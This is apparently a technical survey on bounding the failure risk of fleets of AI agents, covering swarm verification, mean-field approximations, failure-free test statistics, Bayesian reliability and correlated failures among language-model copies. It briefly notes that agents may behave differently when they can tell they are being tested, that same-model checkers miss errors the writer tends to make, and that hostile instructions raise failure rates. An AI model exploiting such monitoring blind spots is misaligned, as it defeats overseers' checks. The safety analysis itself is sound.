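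Another case study has no useful bound. Robots move together along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor whose reading differs from the true position by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. A robot with a sensor stops when it reads 20 or more and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, which is too early, a sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2. If n robots each take one reading there, at least one signals too early with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. The abstract model gives a bound of 1, and no smaller bound would hold for every fleet size, because the true probability approaches 1 as the number of sensors grows.

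When a model has agents act one at a time, a bound over a fixed number of steps can cover very little real time for a large fleet. In the 2019 paper, Lomuscio and Pirovano study robots that leave a nest, search for food and bring it back. They show that a swarm of any size delivers two units of food within six steps with probability at most 0.5. But each step is one action by one robot, so the bound covers only the swarm's first six actions, which 1,000 robots acting in parallel would take almost at once. A monthly bound for a fleet of agents would have to allow for more steps as the fleet grows, and a proof for a fixed number of steps does not cover that. The radio model avoids this problem because all its agents move to the next round together.

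### One agent against any number of others

A fleet operator may want to know whether a monitoring agent can prevent a harm however many of the other agents misbehave. *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) addresses this kind of question by finding the highest probability with which a chosen group of agents can guarantee an outcome, whatever the others do. All agents act at the same time, and each can always choose to do nothing, so this probability can only fall or stay the same as more opponents join the fleet.

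The abstract model gives a lower bound on this probability for every fleet size. For properties with a deadline, the probability gets arbitrarily close to this bound in large enough fleets, so the procedure always gives an answer. The procedure may run forever for properties without a deadline.

In another jamming problem used to test the method, one agent has 15 steps to send three messages over four channels. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 on a free channel and 0.1 on a jammed one. With no attackers, the agent delivers all three messages with probability 0.97. With four attackers, one on each channel, the probability falls to 0.18, and adding a fifth attacker does not change it. This example therefore has a cutoff at five agents, even though it is probabilistic. Computing the limits for every size took about five seconds, compared with about 450 seconds for the fleet of five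 alone.

### Properties that need a large fleet

Some safeguards work only if there are enough agents. If each monitoring agent inspects a particular file with probability 0.05, independently of the others, a fleet needs 90 agents for a 99% probability that at least one inspects it. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* calls a property emergent if it holds for every fleet above some size, which it calls an emergence threshold.

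In the model, all agents choose actions randomly and simultaneously, and the effects depend on which actions occur but not on how many agents perform each one. In a large enough fleet, every possible action will almost certainly be performed by some agent at each step, so in the abstract model, all possible actions occur. If the property must hold with probability x and holds in the abstract model with probability y, it is emergent if y is greater than x and not emergent if y is less than x. If the two are equal, checking the smallest fleet determines whether the property is emergent. This procedure always gives an answer for properties with a deadline.

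To find a threshold, the method lists every route an agent can take before the deadline and calculates how many agents it takes for every route to have at least one agent. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. If P(M) is the probability that M agents together use every route, then M is a threshold when y × P(M) exceeds x.

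In the test case, simulated ants start in one corner of a grid and have to visit every cell. Each ant marks its cell, looks at the four neighbouring cells and moves to the one with the fewest marks, breaking ties at random. The grid wraps around at the edges. On a 3 × 3 grid, seven steps allow two moves, which give eight equally likely routes. The probability that N ants leave at least one route unused is about 8 × (7/8)ᴺ, or 1.01% for 50 ants and 0.88% for 51. This agrees with the published threshold of 51 ants for visiting every cell with probability 0.99. On a 5 × 5 grid with 13 steps, the threshold is 183. On a 10 × 10 grid, the threshold calculation timed out. Fleets smaller than these thresholds may be enough, since ants can visit every cell without using every route.

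The calculation assumes that the ants choose independently. If they all used the same random numbers, they would all take the same route, and no number of ants would cover the grid. Similarly, if a hidden flaw had a 1% chance of making every monitoring agent skip the file, the probability of an inspection could not exceed 99%, however large the fleet.

### Adding faults to the template

Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* lets an analyst list possible faults, such as a variable that changes by one or flips from true to false, and give the probability of each fault for every state and action. Their tool writes these faults into the template and applies the counter abstraction as before. It also adds labels that record whether an agent has ever had a fault and whether it had one in the last step, so that properties can refer to faults.

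Lomuscio and Pirovano return to the foraging robots and add a fault that makes a robot drop its food while moving. The abstract model has about 2 million states and 46 million transitions and takes about 400 seconds to build. The maximum probability of delivering two units of food by a given deadline falls as the probability of the fault rises. If robots always drop their food, they never deliver any. Otherwise the maximum becomes high if the deadline is late enough, and Lomuscio and Pirovano conclude that the protocol has some resilience to the fault.

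That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The abstract model can overestimate what a real swarm achieves, and the figures assume the most favourable scheduler, so they are upper limits on the probability of success and do not show that any swarm reaches them. The same method would give a valid bound for a harmful event, where an operator needs an upper limit.

Faults also occur separately in each robot. In a variant of the method, only some agents are faulty, but each agent still draws its own status at the start. A flaw that all copies share again needs a single draw for the whole fleet, which the environment can make here. If the flaw has probability 0.01, the abstract model then gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of any failure, for every fleet size.

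### Sending one command to every copy

An operator often controls a fleet by sending the same command to every agent, for example to shut them all down. *Controlling a Population* (Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues, 2019) studies when this works for every fleet size. The agents are copies of one finite template, and a command can have several possible effects on an agent. The controller sees every agent's state and chooses the commands, while an adversary chooses how each agent responds. The controller wins if all agents are in a target state at the same moment. The model has no probabilities, so a winning strategy works with certainty.

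An algorithm can decide whether the controller wins for every number of agents. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the algorithm needs time exponential in the size of the template, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

If the controller can win with N agents, it can also win with fewer, because it can act as if the missing agents were copying one of the others. So unless it can win at every size, there is a size from which it can no longer win. In one example, the first command sends each agent to one of M waiting states, chosen by the adversary. Each waiting state has a corresponding second command that permanently loses any agent in that state and sends all the others to the target. With fewer than M agents, at least one waiting state is empty, so the controller can pick the command for that state and win in two steps. With M or more, the adversary can put an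 agent in every waiting state, so any second command loses at least one agent.

In that example the critical size grows in proportion to the template, but in the worst case it is doubly exponential in the number of local states. For scale, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4 billion, and 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 2 × 10¹⁹. Even successful tests on fleets of a million therefore don't prove that a command sequence works at every size. The algorithm avoids testing sizes one by one.

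A controller that wins at every fleet size may still take too long to meet a deadline. Bertrand and colleagues give templates with n local states for which every strategy needs at least about N^((n − 2)/2) steps for a fleet of N agents. With six local states and 100 agents, that is at least about 10,000 steps.

A controller that succeeds for every finite fleet can still fail for an infinite one. In one example, the controller can bring at least one more agent to the target every two steps, so it eventually succeeds with any finite number of agents but never finishes with infinitely many. This difference also matters for approximations that treat a large fleet as infinite.

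### The mean-field limit

The mean-field limit, also called the fluid limit, describes a very large fleet by the share of agents in each local state. It applies if each agent's transition rates depend on the other agents only through these shares. In a fleet of N agents, one transition changes a share by 1/N, and the number of transitions per month is roughly proportional to N. The random variations largely cancel out, leaving typical deviations of order 1/√N in the shares. In 1970 Thomas Kurtz proved that if the rates vary smoothly with the shares, then as N grows, the shares converge over any fixed period to the solution of a set of differential equations.

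Suppose a failed agent's work passes to the others and makes them more likely to fail. If f is the share of the fleet that has failed, let each working agent fail at a rate of a + bf per month, with a = 0.001 and b = 2. The rate is 0.001 when no agent has failed and 0.021 when 1% have. The share that is still working is 1 − f, so

df/dt = (1 − f)(a + bf).

If no agent has failed at the start, the solution is

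f(t) = a(e^((a+b)t) − 1) / (b + a e^((a+b)t)).

The failed share is 0.32% after one month, 2.6% after two, 17% after three and 60% after four. If failed agents did not influence others, it would be 0.4% after four months. An analyst who tested one agent alone would miss the cascade that the equation predicts.

The amount of computation does not depend on N, the number of agents. A template with ten local states needs ten equations whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. By comparison, the exact model of a thousand such agents has about 3 × 10²¹ states. Fleets with several types of agent need a separate set of shares for each type.

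### Checking one agent inside the crowd

Luca Bortolussi and Jane Hillston used this limit in *Fluid Model Checking* (2012) to check properties of a single agent in a large population. In the limit, one agent has no noticeable effect on the shares, but the shares still affect the agent. An analyst can therefore solve the differential equations first, then model the agent as a Markov chain whose rates change over time according to the solution. The chain has only as many states as the template. The paper gives a procedure for checking properties of this chain, including the probability of reaching a bad state by a deadline, and proves that the exact probabilities for a fleet of N agents converge to the computed ones as N grows.

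In the example, agent 17 fails at time t with rate 0.001 + 2f(t). Its probability of failing in the first month is 0.32%. If it survives that month, its probability of failing in the second rises to 2.3% because more of the other agents have failed by then. The calculation also works if agent 17 differs from the rest. If it is twice as sensitive to every cause of failure, the analyst doubles its rate and leaves the equation for the crowd unchanged.

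### Why the limit is not a safety bound

A convergence theorem guarantees that the error becomes small for large enough N, but a safety bound needs a limit on the error for the actual fleet. One can derive such a limit, but it tends to be far too loose. The standard argument bounds the random noise, then multiplies that bound by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the period. For the example with 1,000 agents and one month, it guarantees only that the root-mean-square error in the failed share is below about 0.33, roughly 100 times the predicted share of 0.0032. To guarantee an error below 0.0001 this way, the fleet would need about 11 billion agents.

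The actual error is usually much smaller, but it can still matter for rare failures. Errors in expected shares are typically of order 1/N, which for 1,000 agents means about 0.001 times an unknown constant. If the failure probability must be at most 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.001 is ten times the limit.

Suppose that agents never fail on their own, so a = 0, but one of the 1,000 agents has already failed at the start. As N grows, the initial failed share of 1/N approaches zero, so the limiting equation predicts that no agent ever fails. In the real fleet, the failed agent can cause others to fail, and these can cause further failures. After one month, about 6.3 more agents have failed on average, so each of the other 999 has a risk of about 0.0063, which is 63 times the permitted 1 in 10,000. Starting the equation at f = 0.001 instead of zero would largely correct the average in this case,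 but the theorem still would not bound the remaining error.

An accurate risk estimate for one agent can also be badly misleading about the fleet. With 100 agents and a = 0.001 again, the limit puts each agent's monthly risk at 0.0032, close to the true value of about 0.0030. This implies an average of 0.32 failures per month across the fleet. There are no failures in 90% of months, but once one agent fails, others often follow. An exact calculation gives a 2.0% probability of five or more failures in a month. Treating the agents as independent, each with a risk of 0.0032, would give 0.002%, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000. Any fixed number of agents becomes nearly independent as N grows, but this does not justify multiplying probabilities for all the agents in a fleet of 100.

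The approximation fails at every fleet size if the agents may share a flaw. In a large fleet with a possible hidden flaw, the share of agents that have failed after a month is either about 10% or zero, and never close to the average of 0.1%. The analyst has to solve the equations separately with and without the flaw, then weight the two results by the probability of each case.

The convergence also holds only over a fixed period. Suppose that failed agents recover at a rate of 1 per month, while b is still 2 and a is 0. The limiting equation then has a steady state in which half the fleet has failed, and a large fleet stays near it for a very long time. But any finite fleet eventually reaches a moment when no agent is failed, and no agent fails after that. In other models, a finite fleet can suddenly go from a healthy state to a cascade, so a limiting equation whose solution stays healthy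 forever does not prove that a real fleet will.

For a fleet of moderate size, an analyst can often avoid these problems by returning to exact counting. The example with 1,000 agents has two local states, so its exact model has 1,001 states. With three local states, the model would have 501,501. When the template is too large for exact counting, the differential equations can still show where cascades are likely, but the bound has to come from a method valid for finite N, such as the counter abstraction or a barrier certificate.

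## Estimating the failure probability of a learned agent

The bounds so far start from either a template with known transition probabilities or a known risk, such as the example fleet's 0.001 per agent per month. Neither is known for a trained neural network. An analyst can try to prove properties of the network itself, or run the agent many times and infer an upper limit on its failure probability from the results.

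### Proofs about the network itself

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method for verifying groups of neural agents with memory, such as recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. The method requires a description of the networks and their environment, at least approximately, in linear inequalities. The environment can respond in several ways, and a proof covers all of them, but the model assigns them no probabilities. The method can therefore prove that a failure is impossible, but not that its probability is at most 0.001.

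Properties with a deadline are decidable, because a fixed number of steps translates into a finite set of constraints that a solver can check. Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable in general, though the method still settles some cases, for example by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. A faster technique tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, but its bounds can be far too loose. For one small network, the upper bound on the output after three steps is 3, although the true output is always 0.

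The networks in the experiments have one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units. The method proved within 12 seconds that one of these networks keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. For a simulated moon lander, checking one step took at most 0.1 seconds, but checking ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds. The multi-agent tests had two or four agents and at most nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

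A large language model has billions of parameters, and an agent built on one may take thousands of steps in a month. Nobody has inequalities that describe the agent's users, websites and tools, and an operator who rents the model may not have its weights, so developers and operators test these agents instead.

### Limits from failure-free tests

Let a run be one agent doing a month's work in conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above 0.001, this probability is below 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

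n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

If an agent completes 2,995 runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.001. At the same confidence level, n failure-free runs support an upper bound of roughly 3/n. If one run fails, supporting the 0.001 bound takes about 4,740 runs in total.

Lowering the union bound for 100 agents from 10% to 1% requires a limit of 0.0001 per agent and 29,956 failure-free runs, or about 2,500 years of work by a single agent. Simulation can shorten the testing time if it reproduces a month's work faster than real time. The operator could also test whole fleets, since 299 independent, failure-free months of a 100-agent fleet support the 1% limit without the union bound. That takes almost the same number of agent-months, but it includes the agents' effects on one another.

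These calculations can still hold when the shared weights have a flaw, because the tests measure the risk of the version under test. If that version has the hidden flaw from the earlier example, each run fails with probability 10%, and 29 runs will reveal the flaw with 95% probability. The calculations require the runs to be independent once the version is fixed, and running many copies at once can easily break that condition.

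### Many copies in few situations

Suppose the operator tests 100 copies in the same 30 situations and none of the 3,000 runs fails. Most copies may fail in a situation with a misleading document, while none fail in an easy one. Testing more copies in an easy situation therefore adds little evidence about how they would perform in difficult ones.

Let any two copies in the same situation have outcomes with correlation 0.5, and let different situations be independent. By the variance formula given earlier for exchangeable outcomes, the number of failures in one situation has a variance 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times as large as if the copies were independent. The failure rate over all 3,000 runs is then as uncertain as a rate from

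3,000 / 50.5 ≈ 59

independent runs, a figure that statisticians call the effective sample size. If none of 59 independent runs fails, the 95% limit is about 5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000. Even with a million copies in each of the 30 situations, the effective sample size would be only 60. One copy in each of 3,000 different situations would give the full 3,000.

This conversion is only approximate when no run has failed. It matches the variance of an estimated failure rate, but the limit from failure-free runs depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which the correlation does not determine. If every copy has about a 50% chance of failing in a few dangerous situations and never fails elsewhere, the limit is 5.0%, as the conversion suggests. If instead all copies share one outcome in a random half of the situations and fail independently in the other half, the correlation is still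 0.5, but the second half supplies about 1,500 independent runs and the limit is 0.2%.

No pattern with a correlation of 0.5 gives a limit above 5.1%, so counting the 3,000 runs as 59 is close to the worst case. The analyst has to get the correlation from another source, because runs that all succeed contain no information about how failures cluster. If the analyst can't justify any value below 1, the runs count as only 30 and the limit rises to 9.5%.

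### Adding what the analyst already believes

These limits do not take into account what the analyst knew before testing, such as the record of similar agents. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge through a prior, a distribution that gives the probability of each possible value of the risk before the tests. Few analysts can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only a few beliefs and uses the prior least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with them.

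In the basic case, as Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, present it, the analyst believes with probability θ that the risk is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a risk of exactly ε, where a good agent is most likely to fail a test, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a bad agent is most likely to pass. After n failure-free runs, the probability that the risk is at most b is therefore at least

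θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For b = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the number of runs needed for 95% depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Initial belief that the risk is at most 0.0001 | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The 95% here is the probability that this agent's risk is below the limit, given the stated beliefs, which is different from a classical confidence level. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

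Road testing of autonomous vehicles raises the same problem at a much larger scale. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares the conservative method with a classical calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's example uses a fatality rate of 8.72 per billion miles, which is 20% below that of human drivers in 2013, and its calculation requires 4.97 billion miles of driving. A fleet with exactly that rate would have about 43 fatalities over this distance. If 43 occur, the conservative method requires more miles than RAND's, but if none occur, it can reach high confidence with substantially fewer.

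### Doubts about independence

The formula above still assumes independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption by using a model with two unknowns: the probability x that a test fails, and the probability λ that the next test fails after a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, either all the tests fail or none do, so the probability that all n succeed is 1 − x, however large n is. For example, if x is just above 0.0001, the system passes any number of tests with probability of about 0.9999.

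In one of their examples, an analyst gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and another 5% to negative correlation. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the risk is below the limit rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation makes no visible difference, but the fall happens whenever the analyst gives any probability above zero to positive correlation.

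More failure-free tests can lower the probability that an agent is good if its tests might all succeed or fail together. Suppose an analyst uses a simplified prior with three possibilities: a good agent with a failure probability of 0.0001 per test and independent tests (85% prior probability), a bad agent with a failure probability just above 0.001 and independent tests (10%), and an equally bad agent whose tests all succeed or fail together (5%). After 3,000 failure-free tests, the probability that the agent is good rises to 92%, because a bad agent with independent tests would probably have failed by then. After 30,000, it falls to 46%, because a good agent would pass that many tests only 5% of the time, while a bad agent whose tests all succeed or fail together would pass them 99.9% of the time.

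One failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the probability that the agent is good to almost 100%, because it would rule out the third kind. Salako and Zhao's paper on possibly correlated tests likewise reports scenarios in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some. But the fall depends on the prior. The probability would not go to zero if the analyst gave some probability to an agent that never fails, and their preliminary results suggest that the independence assumption does much less harm in that case. A more practical remedy is to test in varied, separately chosen situations, so that strong correlation becomes hard to believe.

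### Growing the fleet in stages

An operator who can't run enough tests before launch can start with a small fleet, which limits the possible harm, and enlarge it in stages as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe confidence bootstrapping, a version of this idea by Bishop and colleagues. At each stage, conservative inference gives a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited period ahead.

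The 2025 paper by Salako and Muhammad supplies the necessary formula. In a special case of it, the operator believes with probability 0.9 that the agent never fails and has no view about the risk otherwise. After k failure-free agent-months, the worst-case probability of a failure during the next m depends only on the ratio m/k:

| Next stage compared with all operation so far | Highest probability of a failure in that stage |
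|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 2.6% |
| Nine times as long | 7.1% |
| No earlier operation | 10% |

The worst case is an agent with a moderate risk, because one with a very high risk would already have failed and one with a very low risk would probably survive the next stage too. To keep the probability at or below 1% per stage, the operator can add up to about 29% of the agent-months already completed at each stage. After 1,000 failure-free agent-months of testing, the operator could run 290 agents for a month, then 374 the next month. At this rate, the fleet would exceed 10,000 agents in the fifteenth month.

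This schedule relies on a 90% belief that the agent never fails, which is hard to defend for a language model. If a good agent instead has a failure risk of up to 0.0001 a month, then at the upper limit 10,000 independent agents have a 63% probability of at least one failure within a month. Past success then no longer justifies unlimited growth. The calculation also treats agent-months as independent and assumes that conditions stay the same as the fleet grows. A failure that appears only when 1,000 agents share a database would not occur in a fleet of 290. When the agent's version changes, the accumulated record belongs to the old version.

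### What the records leave out

Operating records often show that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. In an August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examine when this matters, using a vehicle's safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. As long as the monitor has not failed, analyses that distinguish the two failure types need the same number of failure-free decisions to reach 95% confidence as analyses that don't.

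If the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an analysis that distinguishes the two types needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that only counts failures. This figure assumes that the analyst can rule out extremely small probabilities for each type. Otherwise, no number of further correct decisions is enough. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor then practically never makes this kind of mistake, so a single instance is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad.

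An agent's log has the same weakness if it records that a task failed but not whether the agent leaked a record or deleted one. If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value.

Missed failures also raise the upper limit on failure probability that runs with no detected failures can support. If the program that checks the agent's work detects only half of all failures, 2,995 such runs support a limit of 0.002 rather than 0.001.

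### Predicting rare failures of language models

Repeated runs in one situation measure the risk in that situation, but provide little evidence about others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully in a single test, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A single test of each request would therefore have missed most of the requests that can produce harmful answers.

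Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments cover single answers, not a month of an agent's work.

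In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict what happens when a model receives many more requests than its developers tested. For each test request, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer. They then fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare such a request is. If the riskiest request in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁴, the line predicts a p of about 0.002 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 0.017 for the riskiest in 100,000.

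The method's forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low this often can help decide where to test further, but they can't replace an upper limit in a fleet bound.

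### When test conditions differ from use

All these estimates can fail if conditions in use differ from those in testing. Jones and colleagues state that they study only an increase in the number of requests, not a change in their kind. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

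If no situation is more than w times as likely in use as in the tests, the risk in use is at most w times the risk in testing. Suppose an agent fails only when it receives hostile instructions, and does so 5% of the time. If 1% of test runs include such instructions, its risk in testing is 0.0005, and it has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If attackers later target 20% of the runs in use, its risk rises to 0.01, ten times the certified limit.

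No finite w exists for situations missing from the tests. If these situations make up 1% of runs in use, the tests can't rule out failure in all of them, so the limit on the failure probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. The union bound for 100 agents then exceeds 100%.

An operator can reduce this problem by testing each kind of situation separately and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in use. If those frequencies change, the operator can recalculate the bound without repeating the tests. If an attacker can choose the situation, only the bound for the worst kind is safe, just as a bound on an MDP has to hold for every scheduler. Even the worst-kind bound is too low if the attacker finds a particular request that is much more dangerous than others of its kind.

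Evidence from earlier operating conditions is still somewhat useful if the analyst can argue that the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to an autonomous vehicle that moves from a setting where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, the worst-case confidence in the safety claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%, but the gain levels off, so more testing in the old setting alone can't raise confidence to 95%.

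## When copies of one model fail together

A limit of 0.001 on each agent's monthly risk of failure only loosely constrains the probability that many agents fail at once. With 100 such agents, the probability that ten or more fail in the same month can be anywhere from zero to 1%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of failures and successes.

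In a common-cause failure, several agents fail because of one shared flaw or event. A flaw in the weights affects every copy, as in the hidden-flaw fleet. An outage at the model's provider or a poisoned document in a shared database can stop or mislead many agents within minutes. Agents can also fail together because they all receive the same difficult input, which happens even to programs written by different people.

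### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. If the programs fail rarely and independently, the vote is almost always right. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why programs written by separate teams cannot be assumed to fail independently.

Let d(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on x. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

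E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. A variance is never negative, so unless every input is equally hard, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a program fails on each hard input with probability 0.5 and never on the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, which is 100 times higher. Two copies of one deterministic program always fail on the same inputs, so they both fail on 0.5% of inputs on average.

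In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the argument to a model that writes code and another that checks it. If b(x) is the probability that the writer makes a certain kind of error on task x, and t(x) is the probability that the checker misses it, the error gets through with probability E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t). Ghanem argues that shared training raises the covariance, because a model is unlikely to flag the patterns it tends to write. An operator can measure this by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. If it misses 30% of the writer's errors but 10% of the others, errors get through three times as often as independence predicts.

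The covariance can also be negative. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that programs deliberately built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students had written separately. The programs failed together far more often than the assumption predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Many of these joint failures came from hard or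 ambiguous parts of the specification.

A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

### Two agents on one mission

Copies of a language model usually choose their words partly at random, so they can respond differently to the same input. The August 2026 preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measures how much this randomness reduces joint failures. The researchers preregistered the main experiment, recording their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis plan before collecting its results. In each of the experiment's 18,000 missions, one agent starts the work and hands it to a second agent to finish. The missions are retail and financial tasks such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist. Ordinary code, not a language model, scores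 each agent's work against fixed rules.

The first agent always runs mistral-small-24b. The second runs the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (ministral-8b) or a model from another vendor (gemma-3-12b-it). Each pairing runs 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
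| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the failures are independent. When at least one of two copies failed, both failed 90% of the time.

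Switching to a different model significantly weakened the association, but it remained strong. The researchers had also predicted that using a model from a different vendor would weaken it further, but the results did not support this. The difference between 131 and 107 is within sampling error, and two smaller experiments with other arrangements of agents had inconsistent results.

The odds ratio is less sensitive than the percentage of joint failures to differences in how often each model fails. Among missions with at least one failure, both agents failed in 74% of cases with the same vendor and 79% with a different one. The same-vendor model, ministral-8b, is weaker and failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for gemma-3-12b-it, which lowers the same-vendor percentage even if the association is just as strong. The researchers disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio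 after seeing the data, but their preregistered measure also shows a weaker association between models from different vendors than between two copies.

A handoff can spread failure, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. The researchers address this with two layouts in which the agents receive each mission separately and never see one another's output. The odds ratio was at least 18 in every condition of both layouts. In one of them, three agents voted, and two always ran mistral-small-24b while the third agent's model changed. The association between those two stayed about the same, as it should if swapping the model causes the changes seen elsewhere. Shared weaknesses therefore explain at least part of the effect, but the preprint does not estimate how much of the 36.3% comes from the handoff.

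Swapping the model also changes how capable the second agent is, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of capability. The main experiment's models are small and fail on more than a third of missions. In a further test, the stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, again mistral-small-24b, failed on 113 missions, including all 33. If the failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures, so the independence estimate is too low by a factor of about 17, compared with 2.5 for the two copies in the main experiment. Because this was a handoff, the first agent's failures may have caused the second's.

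### More accurate models still share their errors

Better models fail less often, but their remaining failures can overlap more. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had five language models infer teammates' hidden traits from their behaviour, with three observers per teammate. GPT-5.4-mini did worst, with an error rate of 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 11%. All three observers were wrong 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. If the observers' errors were independent, these figures would be 3.4% and 0.15%, so assuming independence underestimates the probability of joint failure by a factor of about 5 for GPT-5.4-mini and about 60 for Claude Opus 5.5.

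Different models also share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o (now an old model), Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

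In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%). No vote or other method of selecting one of their answers could have been right on those questions.

Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the answers were multiple-choice, but all of them got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers. At least one model in a large group will often guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. Most agent tasks don't offer a list of options, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failures look rarer than they are.

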